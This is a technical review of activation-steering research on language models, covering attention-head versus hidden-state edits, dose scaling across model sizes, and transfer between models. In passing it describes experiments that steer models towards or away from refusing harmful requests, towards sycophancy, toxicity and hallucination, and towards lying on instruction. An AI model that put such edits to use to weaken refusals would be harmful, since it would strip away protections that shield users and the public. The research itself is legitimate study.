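Adding v = (2, 1) to the head changes the hidden state by 2 × (1, 0, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0, 2). Whatever v is, the hidden state's third number never changes, and its first and fourth always change by the same amount, so the head can move the hidden state only within a two-dimensional subspace.

If the researcher edits a set S of heads in one layer, the changes add up:

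Δh′ = Σ ασₖuₖWₖ, summed over the heads k in S

Edits to several heads in a layer are therefore equivalent to one hidden-state edit just after attention. Editing 48 heads in a 32-layer model amounts to at most 32 hidden-state edits, one for each layer that contains a selected head. Because Δh′ is the same for every token, a developer can also store it in the model as a constant and distribute the steered model like any other.

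With the difference of means, the two kinds of steering are even more closely related. Let dₖ be the difference of means at head k, and let D and D′ be the differences of means in the hidden state before and after attention. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so

D′ = D + Σ dₖWₖ, summed over all heads in the layer

The hidden-state direction D′ therefore contains every head's direction, along with everything earlier layers added. Selecting heads keeps some of these terms and drops the rest. This helps if the dropped terms mostly reflect other differences between the two groups of texts, such as length or wording, but weakens the edit if they represent the concept.

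How much a head can contribute also depends on the model's width. If a useful hidden-state direction is unrelated to a head, on average only 3.1% of the direction's squared length lies within the head's subspace in Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.6% in Llama 3.1 70B, whose hidden state is twice as wide. This limit doesn't apply to a head that writes the concept, because the direction it writes lies entirely within its subspace.

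The restriction disappears when the researcher edits every head in a layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 32 heads of 128 numbers, or 4,096 in total, which is also the size of the hidden state. If W_O is invertible, some combination of head edits can produce any change to the hidden state, so steering all the heads is equivalent to steering the hidden state.

Edits accumulate across layers. A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the hidden state at layer 20, though the layers in between may amplify or offset it. Adding the same vector at ten layers can therefore produce ten times the total change of adding it at one. This means that comparing steering heads in many layers with steering the hidden state at one layer also compares different amounts of total change.

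### The same 48 heads in a larger model

Keeping K fixed makes head steering a smaller intervention in a larger model. Forty-eight heads are 4.7% of the 1,024 heads in a 7B or 8B Llama model but 0.9% of the 5,120 in a 70B model. In *honest llama 7B*, the Hugging Face developer jujipotle released a 7B Llama model with Inference-Time Intervention built in, using K = 48 and α = 15. Jujipotle used the same settings for the 70B chat version of Llama 2, which steered a fifth as large a share of the heads as in the 7B model.

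The effect on the hidden state does not necessarily shrink by the same factor. Suppose each of N heads adds a vector of the same length to the hidden state, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. The length of their sum is then proportional to √N. If K edits of equal length all push in the same direction, their total length is proportional to K, so the dose is proportional to K/√N. If the edits point in unrelated directions, the dose is proportional to √(K/N).

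| | 8B, K = 48 | 70B, K = 48 | 70B, K = 107 | 70B, K = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads | 4.7% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Relative dose, same direction | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Relative dose, unrelated directions | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With K fixed at 48, the dose in the 70B model is slightly less than half the dose in the 8B model. Editing the same share of heads in both models matches the 8B dose only if the edits are unrelated, and gives more than twice that dose if they all push in the same direction. The table is only a rough guide, because real heads differ in size and feed-forward blocks also add to the hidden state. But it shows that editing a fixed number or a fixed share of heads doesn't keep the intervention constant as models grow.

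A weaker result with 48 heads in the 70B model could therefore mean that the concept is more spread out, or just that the intervention is weaker. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying K and α separately at both sizes.

### Sycophancy in two small models

Genadi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of steering locations. They could read sycophancy from the hidden state almost perfectly. To make the model less sycophantic, they subtracted a trained probe's direction at attention heads, feed-forward outputs or the hidden state. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt.

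| | Gemma 3 4B: sycophancy rate | Gemma 3 4B: second answer correct | Llama 3.2 3B: sycophancy rate | Llama 3.2 3B: second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction at heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction at heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction at feed-forward outputs | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
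| Probe direction at hidden state | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, of which each model at first answered about half correctly. Llama abandoned 21 of 84 correct answers with head steering, compared with 38 of 86 with hidden-state steering and 44 of 85 without steering. Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 with head steering and 35 of 86 without steering, a difference of about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

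In Llama, steering the heads in a random direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 9 points, slightly more than steering the hidden state in the probe direction did. The hidden-state result is therefore no better than one would expect from steering at random.

With steering, Gemma's second answers became 11 points more accurate, but the counts suggest that resistance to the user's doubt explains less than half of this gain. About 18 more second answers were correct. In about eight of these, the model kept a correct first answer, and in the other ten it corrected a wrong one.

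Genadi and colleagues ran another test on a different split of the questions, with the same number of heads and the same strength. Head steering raised the accuracy of second answers by 9.7 points in Gemma but only 3.6 in Llama, which had gained 12.1 points in the main test and shown the clearest advantage for heads there. (The table labels these figures as sycophancy rates, but its columns and the discussion suggest that they are accuracies.) A different language model graded the answers, which may explain part of the change.

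The head edits had another advantage, because Genadi and colleagues searched over many combinations of K and α for the heads but steered the hidden state one layer at a time. They tried several layers at once only for feed-forward outputs in Llama, where second-answer accuracy fell from 41.5% with one layer to 36.0% with four. They kept the strength at each layer fixed, so the total strength grew with the number of layers. Splitting the single-layer strength across four layers might have worked better.

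Steering the heads also reduced sycophancy on questions from other tests, though in three of the four cases the drop was smaller than in the main test. In Gemma the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC Challenge. In Llama it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about the same as with the instruction to stay truthful, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC Challenge.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by making these heads attend less to the user's doubt. The most accurate heads do attend strongly to the later part of the dialogue. But steering changes a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so it cannot directly change where that head attends at that token. It could offset the information the head retrieved, or change where heads in later layers attend.

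The steering direction matters as well as the location. In Gemma, steering heads along the truthful direction from Inference-Time Intervention made both answers more accurate but hardly changed the sycophancy rate. About a third of the 32 most accurate heads for sycophancy were also among the top 32 for truthfulness, but the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22.

### Choosing heads by their causal effect

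Inference-Time Intervention selects heads by probe accuracy, but the heads with the most accurate probes are often not the ones that drive behaviour. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead select heads by their effect on whole responses. They tested SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B on three tasks: refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user loves, and answering in verse.

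The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only slightly, such as the same question with an instruction to answer in prose or in verse. The model answers both. The researchers then run the prose prompt again, replace the output of one head with its output from the verse prompt, and compute

score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

A head scores high if replacing it makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose response. The score does not subtract the value without any replacement, but this does not affect the ranking because that value is the same for every head.

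Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each head by estimating all the heads' scores from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. On average, it did as well as the full method. Scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero worked much worse, with an average success rate of 26%, about the same as choosing heads at random.

A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it the top rating for the concept, relevance and fluency. The averages below cover the three models and three tasks.

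| Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference of means | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Replace the output with a scaled average | 39% | 37% | 27% |
| Use a trained edit | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 34% | 27% |

Most of patching's advantage over probes comes from steering with the difference of means, where patching did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the other two methods, the average gap is about 2 points, and probes sometimes did much better. For verse in Qwen, for example, replacing outputs with an average succeeded 45% of the time at heads chosen by probe and 20% at heads chosen by patching.

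These averages also understate the effect of selection on small sets of heads. They cover twelve values of K, from 1% to 100% of the heads, and ten strengths. At 100%, every selection method edits the same heads, so the methods' true success rates can't differ. On the other hand, the researchers chose the heads, computed the vectors and measured success on the same 50 pairs of prompts. On prompts from other datasets, steering with the selected settings succeeded 40–80% of the time for refusal, 20–80% for verse and only 10–30% for sycophancy.

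Selecting heads may not be necessary. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that adding the unscaled difference of means to every head often worked about as well as making a stronger edit to a selected few, depending on the model and the task. They did not steer the hidden state separately, but editing all the heads in a layer is equivalent to editing the hidden state there. Their all-heads condition is therefore a form of hidden-state steering at every layer, and steering only a few heads had no general advantage over it.

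The total dose helps explain why the two approaches performed similarly. For refusal and verse, the best settings with the difference of means edited 8% or 9% of heads at 6 to 10 times the natural difference. Multiplying the share of heads by the strength gives a total dose of 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 1 for an unscaled edit to every head. This measure is rough because heads differ in how much they contribute, but it suggests that the selective edits concentrated a similar total dose in fewer heads.

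The methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower MMLU scores most, even though we might expect editing fewer heads to do less damage to unrelated abilities. A weak edit to every head steered well with little loss in MMLU, but editing all heads sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that selecting heads may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once.

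### Is a quarter of the heads still a few?

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* steered political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B by editing 256 of its 1,024 attention heads. The researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes, trained on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and steered each along its difference of means. They then had the model agree or disagree with the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. In English, the edits shifted the model's average position in the intended direction for all eleven prompt wordings.

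Editing a quarter of the heads means editing an average of eight per layer, which together can reach up to 1,024 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. That is too broad to count as localised for the size hypothesis. In a 70B model, the same share would be 1,280 heads. The edits were also strong. With α = 25 and equal numbers of liberal and conservative texts, they moved each edited head's output at least 12.5 times the distance between the two groups' averages.

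The researchers compared 256 heads with 512, so their results don't show whether 10 or 50 would have been enough. A more informative experiment would plot the shift against the number of heads steered, then repeat the test with random heads. In the haiku task, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reached 100% success by steering a random 3% of heads. Success with 256 probe-selected heads is therefore weak evidence that those particular heads carry political leaning.

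The side effects varied greatly by language. At α = 25, an average of at most 1.4 of the 62 English answers were unusable. When the researchers steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, the number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test. Steering towards conservative answers in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. A shift in the average position is hard to interpret when many answers are unusable.

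### Head steering at 70 billion parameters

A small number of heads can still change behaviour in a large model. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) studied the 70B chat version of Llama 2 under instructions to lie. Probing, patching and concept erasure (removing the information that a linear probe could use) all identified the same five layers as important. The researchers then changed the model's behaviour by intervening on 46 heads, or 0.9% of the total.

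This counts against the strongest version of the size hypothesis, in which concepts in large models are spread so widely that editing a few heads has no effect. It doesn't show whether lying depends on more or fewer heads than in a smaller model. Lying on instruction may also be especially easy to steer by editing heads, because the instruction can reach later tokens only through attention.

The studies differ too much to compare their results across model sizes. Genadi and colleagues compared heads with the hidden state in models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared ways of choosing heads in models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. The political study surveyed the leanings of Llama 3.1 70B but steered only the 8B model. The lying and honesty experiments both used 70B models, but one edited heads, the other used a single direction at one layer, and they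 measured success differently.

Limited computing power is one reason for the gap. In *honest llama2 chat 7B*, Li, writing as likenneth, said he did not have a large enough GPU to build the intervention into the larger Llama 2 models.

The algebra of head edits suggests a fair way to compare the two methods. In both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a researcher could select heads for the same concept, compute the total change Δh′ they cause at each layer, and then steer the hidden state at the same layers with vectors of the same lengths. The two sets of edits would then differ only in direction. If the selected heads lost their advantage in the 70B model even with a larger K, that would be evidence that steering a few heads becomes less effective as models get larger.

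## Does steering get weaker in larger models?

No reliable evidence shows that steering generally gets weaker as models grow. One study of Llama 2 found a steep fall, but it tested a single behaviour in three models and did not check whether each model received the same dose. Results in other model families are mixed. In Pythia, for example, Billa found that steering effects grew about 3.4-fold from 160M to 6.9B parameters. How researchers compute a steering vector and set its strength can also change the result more than model size does.

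### A steep fall in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B towards and away from refusing harmful requests (*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*). Each question paired a request, such as one for help stealing money, with two possible answers, one that refused and one that complied.

At every layer, they averaged the last token's hidden state over each of the two kinds of answer, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled this vector to the average length of the differences for individual questions. On separate questions, they then added or subtracted the vector at every token, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

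The largest change at any layer was smaller in larger models. Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is this peak effect. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B.

The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study has three models. A curve of this form can pass exactly through almost any three values that keep falling, so a good fit would not show that the decline is exponential. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the curve also predicts a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

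Ali and colleagues' fitted curve gives little support to their suggestion that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the edit. Steering worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4, which leaves roughly 19 layers after the edit in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. If the extra layers caused steering to weaken, most of the decline should come between 13B and 70B, but 92% of the decline on the curve comes between 7B and 13B.

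Another possible cause is that the larger models were more confident before steering. At all three sizes, subtracting the vector changed the answers more than adding it did. Ali and colleagues think this is because safety training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal. Confidence can distort a comparison of sizes in the same way. For example, an edit that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 reduces the probability of refusal by 35 points in a model that starts at 90%, but by only 6 points in one that starts at 99%. Reporting the change in log-odds would avoid this problem.

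### One coefficient, two doses

Ali and colleagues do not report how long their vectors were relative to the hidden states, so they may have steered the three models at different relative strengths. For example, if the hidden state has a length of 50 in a small model and 200 in a large one, a vector of length 10 is 20% as long as the hidden state in the small model but only 5% as long in the large one.

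The next block in each model starts by rescaling the hidden state to a standard length. If the vector is perpendicular to the original hidden state, the edit makes up 0.196 of the rescaled state's length in the small model and 0.050 in the large one. A behaviour that responds in proportion to this number would look four times as hard to steer in the large model, only because the large model received a quarter of the dose. The researcher can correct this by setting the dose directly:

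h → h + c‖h‖v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, v/‖v‖ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and c is the dose. With c = 0.2, the vector added in both models is 20% as long as the hidden state.

Even models of similar size can need very different coefficients. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The success rate rose with the coefficient and then fell, because the concept did not appear in the answer when the edit was too weak, and the model no longer answered the prompt coherently when it was too strong. With vectors from trained probes, Llama 3.2 3B needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller than Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did.

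Two edits with matched doses may not be equally strong, because models can respond differently to the same relative change. A researcher could instead measure an edit against the natural difference between activations for two kinds of prompt, but this gives a different comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors in one Qwen and one Llama model. The Qwen vector that worked was about ten times as long as the Llama vector, but only about three times as long relative to the natural differences (77 times the natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama).

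Natural-sized edits hardly worked in either model. For comparison, the researchers replaced the hidden state at every layer with the one from a prompt with the target answer. Full-length function vectors produced 54% of the effect of this replacement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but less than 2% when shrunk to the natural size.

### An audit of steering across sizes

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that uneven doses can contribute to an apparent trend with model size. For each concept, such as Paris, they took the difference of means between sentences about it and neutral sentences, then added this direction to the model's activations while it completed neutral prompts.

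At first they used an unscaled direction, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured steering by the probability of the target's first token. Steering appeared to get steadily stronger across five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the opposite of the Llama 2 result. But the length of the unscaled direction varied between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, with no regular relation to model size. The same coefficient could therefore add a vector more than twice as large, relative to the hidden state, in one model as in another.

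Wu and colleagues then scaled each edit to the hidden state. They used some concepts to choose the layer and dose, and tested those settings on other concepts. Their main measure became how much an edit raised the log-probability of words for the target concept, such as "Eiffel", relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction favoured the target words, the control's direction favoured the control words, and random directions favoured neither.

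| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed, same layer and dose for all models | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts that passed, layer and dose chosen for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect, layer and dose chosen for each model | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The first row used a layer that was too early at every model size, so its apparent collapse in larger models could be misleading. That layer was two thirds of the way through each network, but when the researchers chose the layer for each model, every model did best at a relative depth of about 0.8. The first row also used a dose of 100% and seems to rest on only eight concepts, while the other rows use 24.

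In the last row, the effect rises by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This trend is not statistically significant, but the interval does not rule out a moderate rise.

To find out which choice caused the original trend, Wu and colleagues analysed four combinations of scaled or unscaled edits and fixed or separately chosen settings. None had a significant trend. All four used the new log-probability measure, so the original trend depended partly on scoring only the first token. A weaker trend may remain, however, because the slope with unscaled edits and fixed settings was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62 that barely includes zero.

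With scaled edits and chosen settings, the slope was again 0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to 4.05, about eight times as wide as in the main analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts would normally make an interval at most 1.4 times as wide, so the precision of the main result is doubtful.

### What five models can exclude

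The main interval allows for the choice of concepts but treats the five models as fixed. Alibaba trained them separately, and their average effects vary widely for reasons other than size. The average effect falls from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B, then rises to 13.2 at 8B.

An ordinary regression on the five averages takes this scatter into account. It gives a slope of 0.30 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 4.3. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so at the lower end of the interval the effect would fall by 17 in total, which is more than the average effect of 12. Five models are therefore too few to rule out a strong general trend in either direction. However, steering does not always stop working by 14B, because the effect was significantly above zero in every model.

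The effect was also above zero in all five models from 24B to 72B, but it was weaker in some of the larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. In Llama, it was 11.0 at both 1B and 8B but 4.5 at 70B. In Qwen3, it fell from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B. In Gemma 2, it rose slightly, from 21.0 at 9B to 22.9 at 27B.

Wu and colleagues do not interpret the lower values as a decline, because they searched fewer settings in the larger models. The smallest dose they tried in those models was 50%, compared with 25% in the smaller Qwen3 models. Effects tend to peak at low or intermediate doses and then fall, so the search may have missed the best dose for some large models. A finer search at 70B would show whether the difference is real.

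The audit did not include Llama 2 or refusal. Uneven doses may have caused the fall that Ali and colleagues found, but nobody has repeated their experiment with matched doses.

### Edits that fade within a few layers

Later layers can weaken an edit, as the "drown out" explanation requires, but whether they do depends on the vector. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate, after each sentence of a story, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the hidden state and used the probe weights as steering vectors.

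Adding the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected its effect on the activations at first, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers added probe vectors over about seven layers, the effect lasted until the output. A difference-of-means vector worked when added at a single layer.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers, but there are at least two other possible causes. First, the hidden state typically gets longer as each block adds to it. If its length grows from 50 to 200 after the edit, a dose of 20% shrinks to 5% even if no later layer corrects it. Second, Henry found that a concept's direction can change from layer to layer, so a probe at a later layer may not detect the vector even if it is still there.

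Editing more layers counteracts all three causes, so its success does not show which one was responsible. It also increases the total amount added. Steering at one layer with about seven times the strength would show whether the range of layers mattered or only the total amount added.

The function-vector experiments showed a similar difference between changing one layer and changing many. Replacing the hidden state at every layer with the one from the target prompt produced the target answer on all 64 prompts, while replacing it at only one layer had almost no effect in either model.

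Neither study compares fading across model sizes. A researcher could test whether larger models weaken edits more by applying the same dose to an 8B and a 70B model at the same relative depth and measuring how much of the edit remains after each layer. Plotting the results against both the number of layers and relative depth would show whether extra layers cause more fading.

### Models that correct themselves in the middle of an answer

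A model can also recover from steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it with a sparse-autoencoder feature for body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly correct explanation.

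Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart.

Weaker edits probably don't explain the difference. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature until the first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100, so they matched the edits by effect rather than by vector length.

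The difference could still come from something other than size. Gemma 2 27B is more than three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, yet it also rarely corrected itself. The two Llama models come from different releases, and they were edited at different depths. The edit was 41% of the way through the 70B model and 59% of the way through the 8B model, which left 47 layers after it in the larger model and 13 in the smaller one. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

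Llama 3.3 70B seems to restart mainly in reaction to the text it has already written. When given an off-topic opening without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. With steering still active, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half succeeded. Steering therefore made it harder for the model to recover from the off-topic answers that steering had originally caused.

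When McKenzie and colleagues told the models to stop and return to the subject if they noticed themselves drifting, the restart rate in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The increase was greater in larger models than in smaller ones. Someone comparing steering across sizes should therefore leave such instructions out of the prompt, or at least use the same ones for every model.

Self-correction cannot explain the Llama 2 result, because Ali and colleagues scored the choice between two given answers, so the models could not restart. In longer answers, self-correction at a rate of 3.8% would lower the average effect only slightly. However, that rate includes only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model returned to the subject without an explicit correction.

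### Failures caused by the steering method

A concept may seem impossible to steer because the researcher computed its steering vector badly. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and kinds of expert. For each, they compared ordinary prompts with prompts that first told the model to adopt the concept, for example by playing someone who is afraid of marriage.

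An earlier method took the activations from the same token at every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, whichever of the last four tokens attended most strongly to the instruction. All four are template tokens that mark the start of the model's reply, but they carry the concept to very different degrees. Steering towards fears in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded about 10% of the time with vectors from one of these tokens and about 75% of the time with vectors from another.

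Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels used to train the vectors. The earlier method assigned 1 to every prompt that contained the instruction and 0 to every other prompt. But an instruction to fear snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky. They therefore replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction.

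In Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier method had a success rate of 49.3%. Choosing the token by attention raised it to 78.2%, and using attention as the label raised it to 94.8%. Researchers using the earlier method would have concluded that about half of these concepts were hard to steer.

The 70B results show how much a comparison of sizes can depend on such choices.

| | Labels of 0 or 1 | Attention as label | Attention as label, three times the data |
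|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

Steering works slightly better on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B model when the labels are 0 or 1, but 22 points worse when attention is the label and the amount of data is the same. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers trained the 70B vectors on three times as much data, though they also rescaled the data in that experiment. A 70B model may need more examples to produce a good vector because its hidden state is wider.

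These success rates are somewhat optimistic. Davarmanesh and colleagues asked five questions per concept and, for each question, kept the best result from six to ten coefficients. A user who must choose one coefficient in advance would do worse. The new labels still helped when both kinds of label used the same range of coefficients, so the extra coefficients do not explain the benefit.

Another reason a fixed coefficient is a poor basis for comparing model sizes is that the useful range differs between models. It was 0.55 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 to 0.58 in Llama 3.1 70B, but 6 to 9.5 in Qwen2.5 14B and 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5 32B. The larger model needed a smaller coefficient in Llama and a larger one in Qwen, even though all the vectors had a length of 1. The researchers edited nearly every layer, which meant 79 edits in the 70B model and 31 in the 8B model. This may be why each edit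 could be smaller in the 70B model.

### Steering at two sizes in OLMo and Gemma

Two other studies compared sizes within one model family. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B towards sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and answers that contradict a given text. They computed the steering vectors in four ways and edited the hidden state at every layer. The 7B model did better in most of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

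Deshpande and colleagues used ten steering strengths but did not scale them to the length of the hidden state, so the strengths may have suited the 7B model better. They describe earlier evidence on model size as contradictory. Their result adds to the evidence that steering gets weaker in larger models, but it does not settle whether the choice of strengths explains the decline.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) handled steering strength more carefully. The benchmark compares steering with prompting and further training in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model rates each answer on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply.

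The researchers scaled the steering strength to each concept's largest activation. They then chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Their method, ReFT-r1, trains a direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

| | 2B, depth 0.38 | 9B, depth 0.48 | 2B, depth 0.77 | 9B, depth 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.178 | 0.158 |
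| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.509 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.731 | 1.072 |

Near the middle of the network, both steering methods score about the same at 2B and 9B. At the deeper layers they score somewhat lower in the larger model, but the layer matters more than the size. Moving from the earlier to the later layer lowers the difference-of-means score by 40% in the 2B model and 51% in the 9B model. The concepts also differ between layers and models, so small differences between columns may reflect the concepts instead of the model. (Prompting does not involve a layer, and its scores vary within a model only because of the different concepts.)

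Prompting scores improve by about 50% from 2B to 9B. ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer scores nearly as well as prompting in the smaller model, but reaches only 59% of the prompting score in the larger one. Relative to prompting, steering gets weaker with size in these two models, even where its own score stays the same.

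## Can a location found in a small model be used in a larger one?

A location found in a small model is a useful place to start searching in a larger one, but the search is still necessary. Researchers have moved steering directions from small models into much larger ones by learning a map between their hidden states, though they still had to tune the steering strength in each model. No study appears to have done the same for single attention heads.

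### Head numbers and layer numbers

A head's number in one model doesn't identify a similar head in a separately trained model. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their slices of W_O, leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. (With grouped-query attention, each head also has to keep its keys and values.) There is therefore no reason to expect head 16 in layer 11, which stood out in Robbani's study of Mistral 7B, to match the head with the same number in a separately trained model, even one of the same shape. Numbers are more likely to match between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, because fine-tuning starts from the same heads.

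Layer numbers carry more information because layers run in a fixed order, but researchers match them in several ways. *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) uses the same layer number in both models and leaves a better rule to future work. Matching by number pairs layer 20 of a 28-layer model with layer 20 of a 94-layer one, so the relative depth drops from 0.71 to 0.21. Other researchers match relative depth or count back from the last layer.

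In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared such rules with a learned match. They used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which form 42 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a small network to predict all the hidden states of one model from those of the other. The network includes a table of weights that shows how much each source layer contributes to each target layer. They then tested whether they could match the predicted states to the right prompts and layers by similarity.

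From smaller to larger models, the top-1 retrieval score was 0.81 with learned weights and 0.69 with relative depth. From larger to smaller models, it was 0.85 with learned weights and 0.76 with either relative depth or counting from the end. The learned weights mostly followed the order of the layers, but each target layer used several neighbouring source layers, so a layer in the small model has no exact counterpart in the larger one. These scores are for whole hidden states, not a single concept, but they suggest starting at the same relative depth and searching nearby layers.

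### Published settings in models they were not designed for

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The original studies had tested each method on only a few models.

DoLa changes the probability of each next word by comparing the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer. It assumes that correct answers gain probability gradually across layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the 7B model from the first Llama family, on which its developers had reported results. It did not improve accuracy in any of the three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. In many models, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing layers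 could not distinguish them.

The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. One adds a function vector, which combines the outputs of selected heads, to the hidden state at one layer. The other takes an entire hidden state from a prompt with examples, called a task vector, and uses it to replace the hidden state at the same layer for a prompt without examples. Da Silva and colleagues used eleven tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and compared each method's accuracy with the model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples.

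| Share of model-task combinations that reached | Half of the five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, settings searched for each model and task | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for new settings more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%, so copying the settings was a large part of the problem. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, which is more than 5,000 combinations in an 80-layer model. They reported the best score from 50 test pairs per task, so some of the winning combinations will have been lucky and the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated.

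The number of heads needed varied greatly even between models of similar size. When the task was to name a country's capital, GPT-J 6B came close to its best score with a function vector built from two of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The best layer also varied widely. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, head counts, widths and attention types, and found no pattern that explained where the methods failed.

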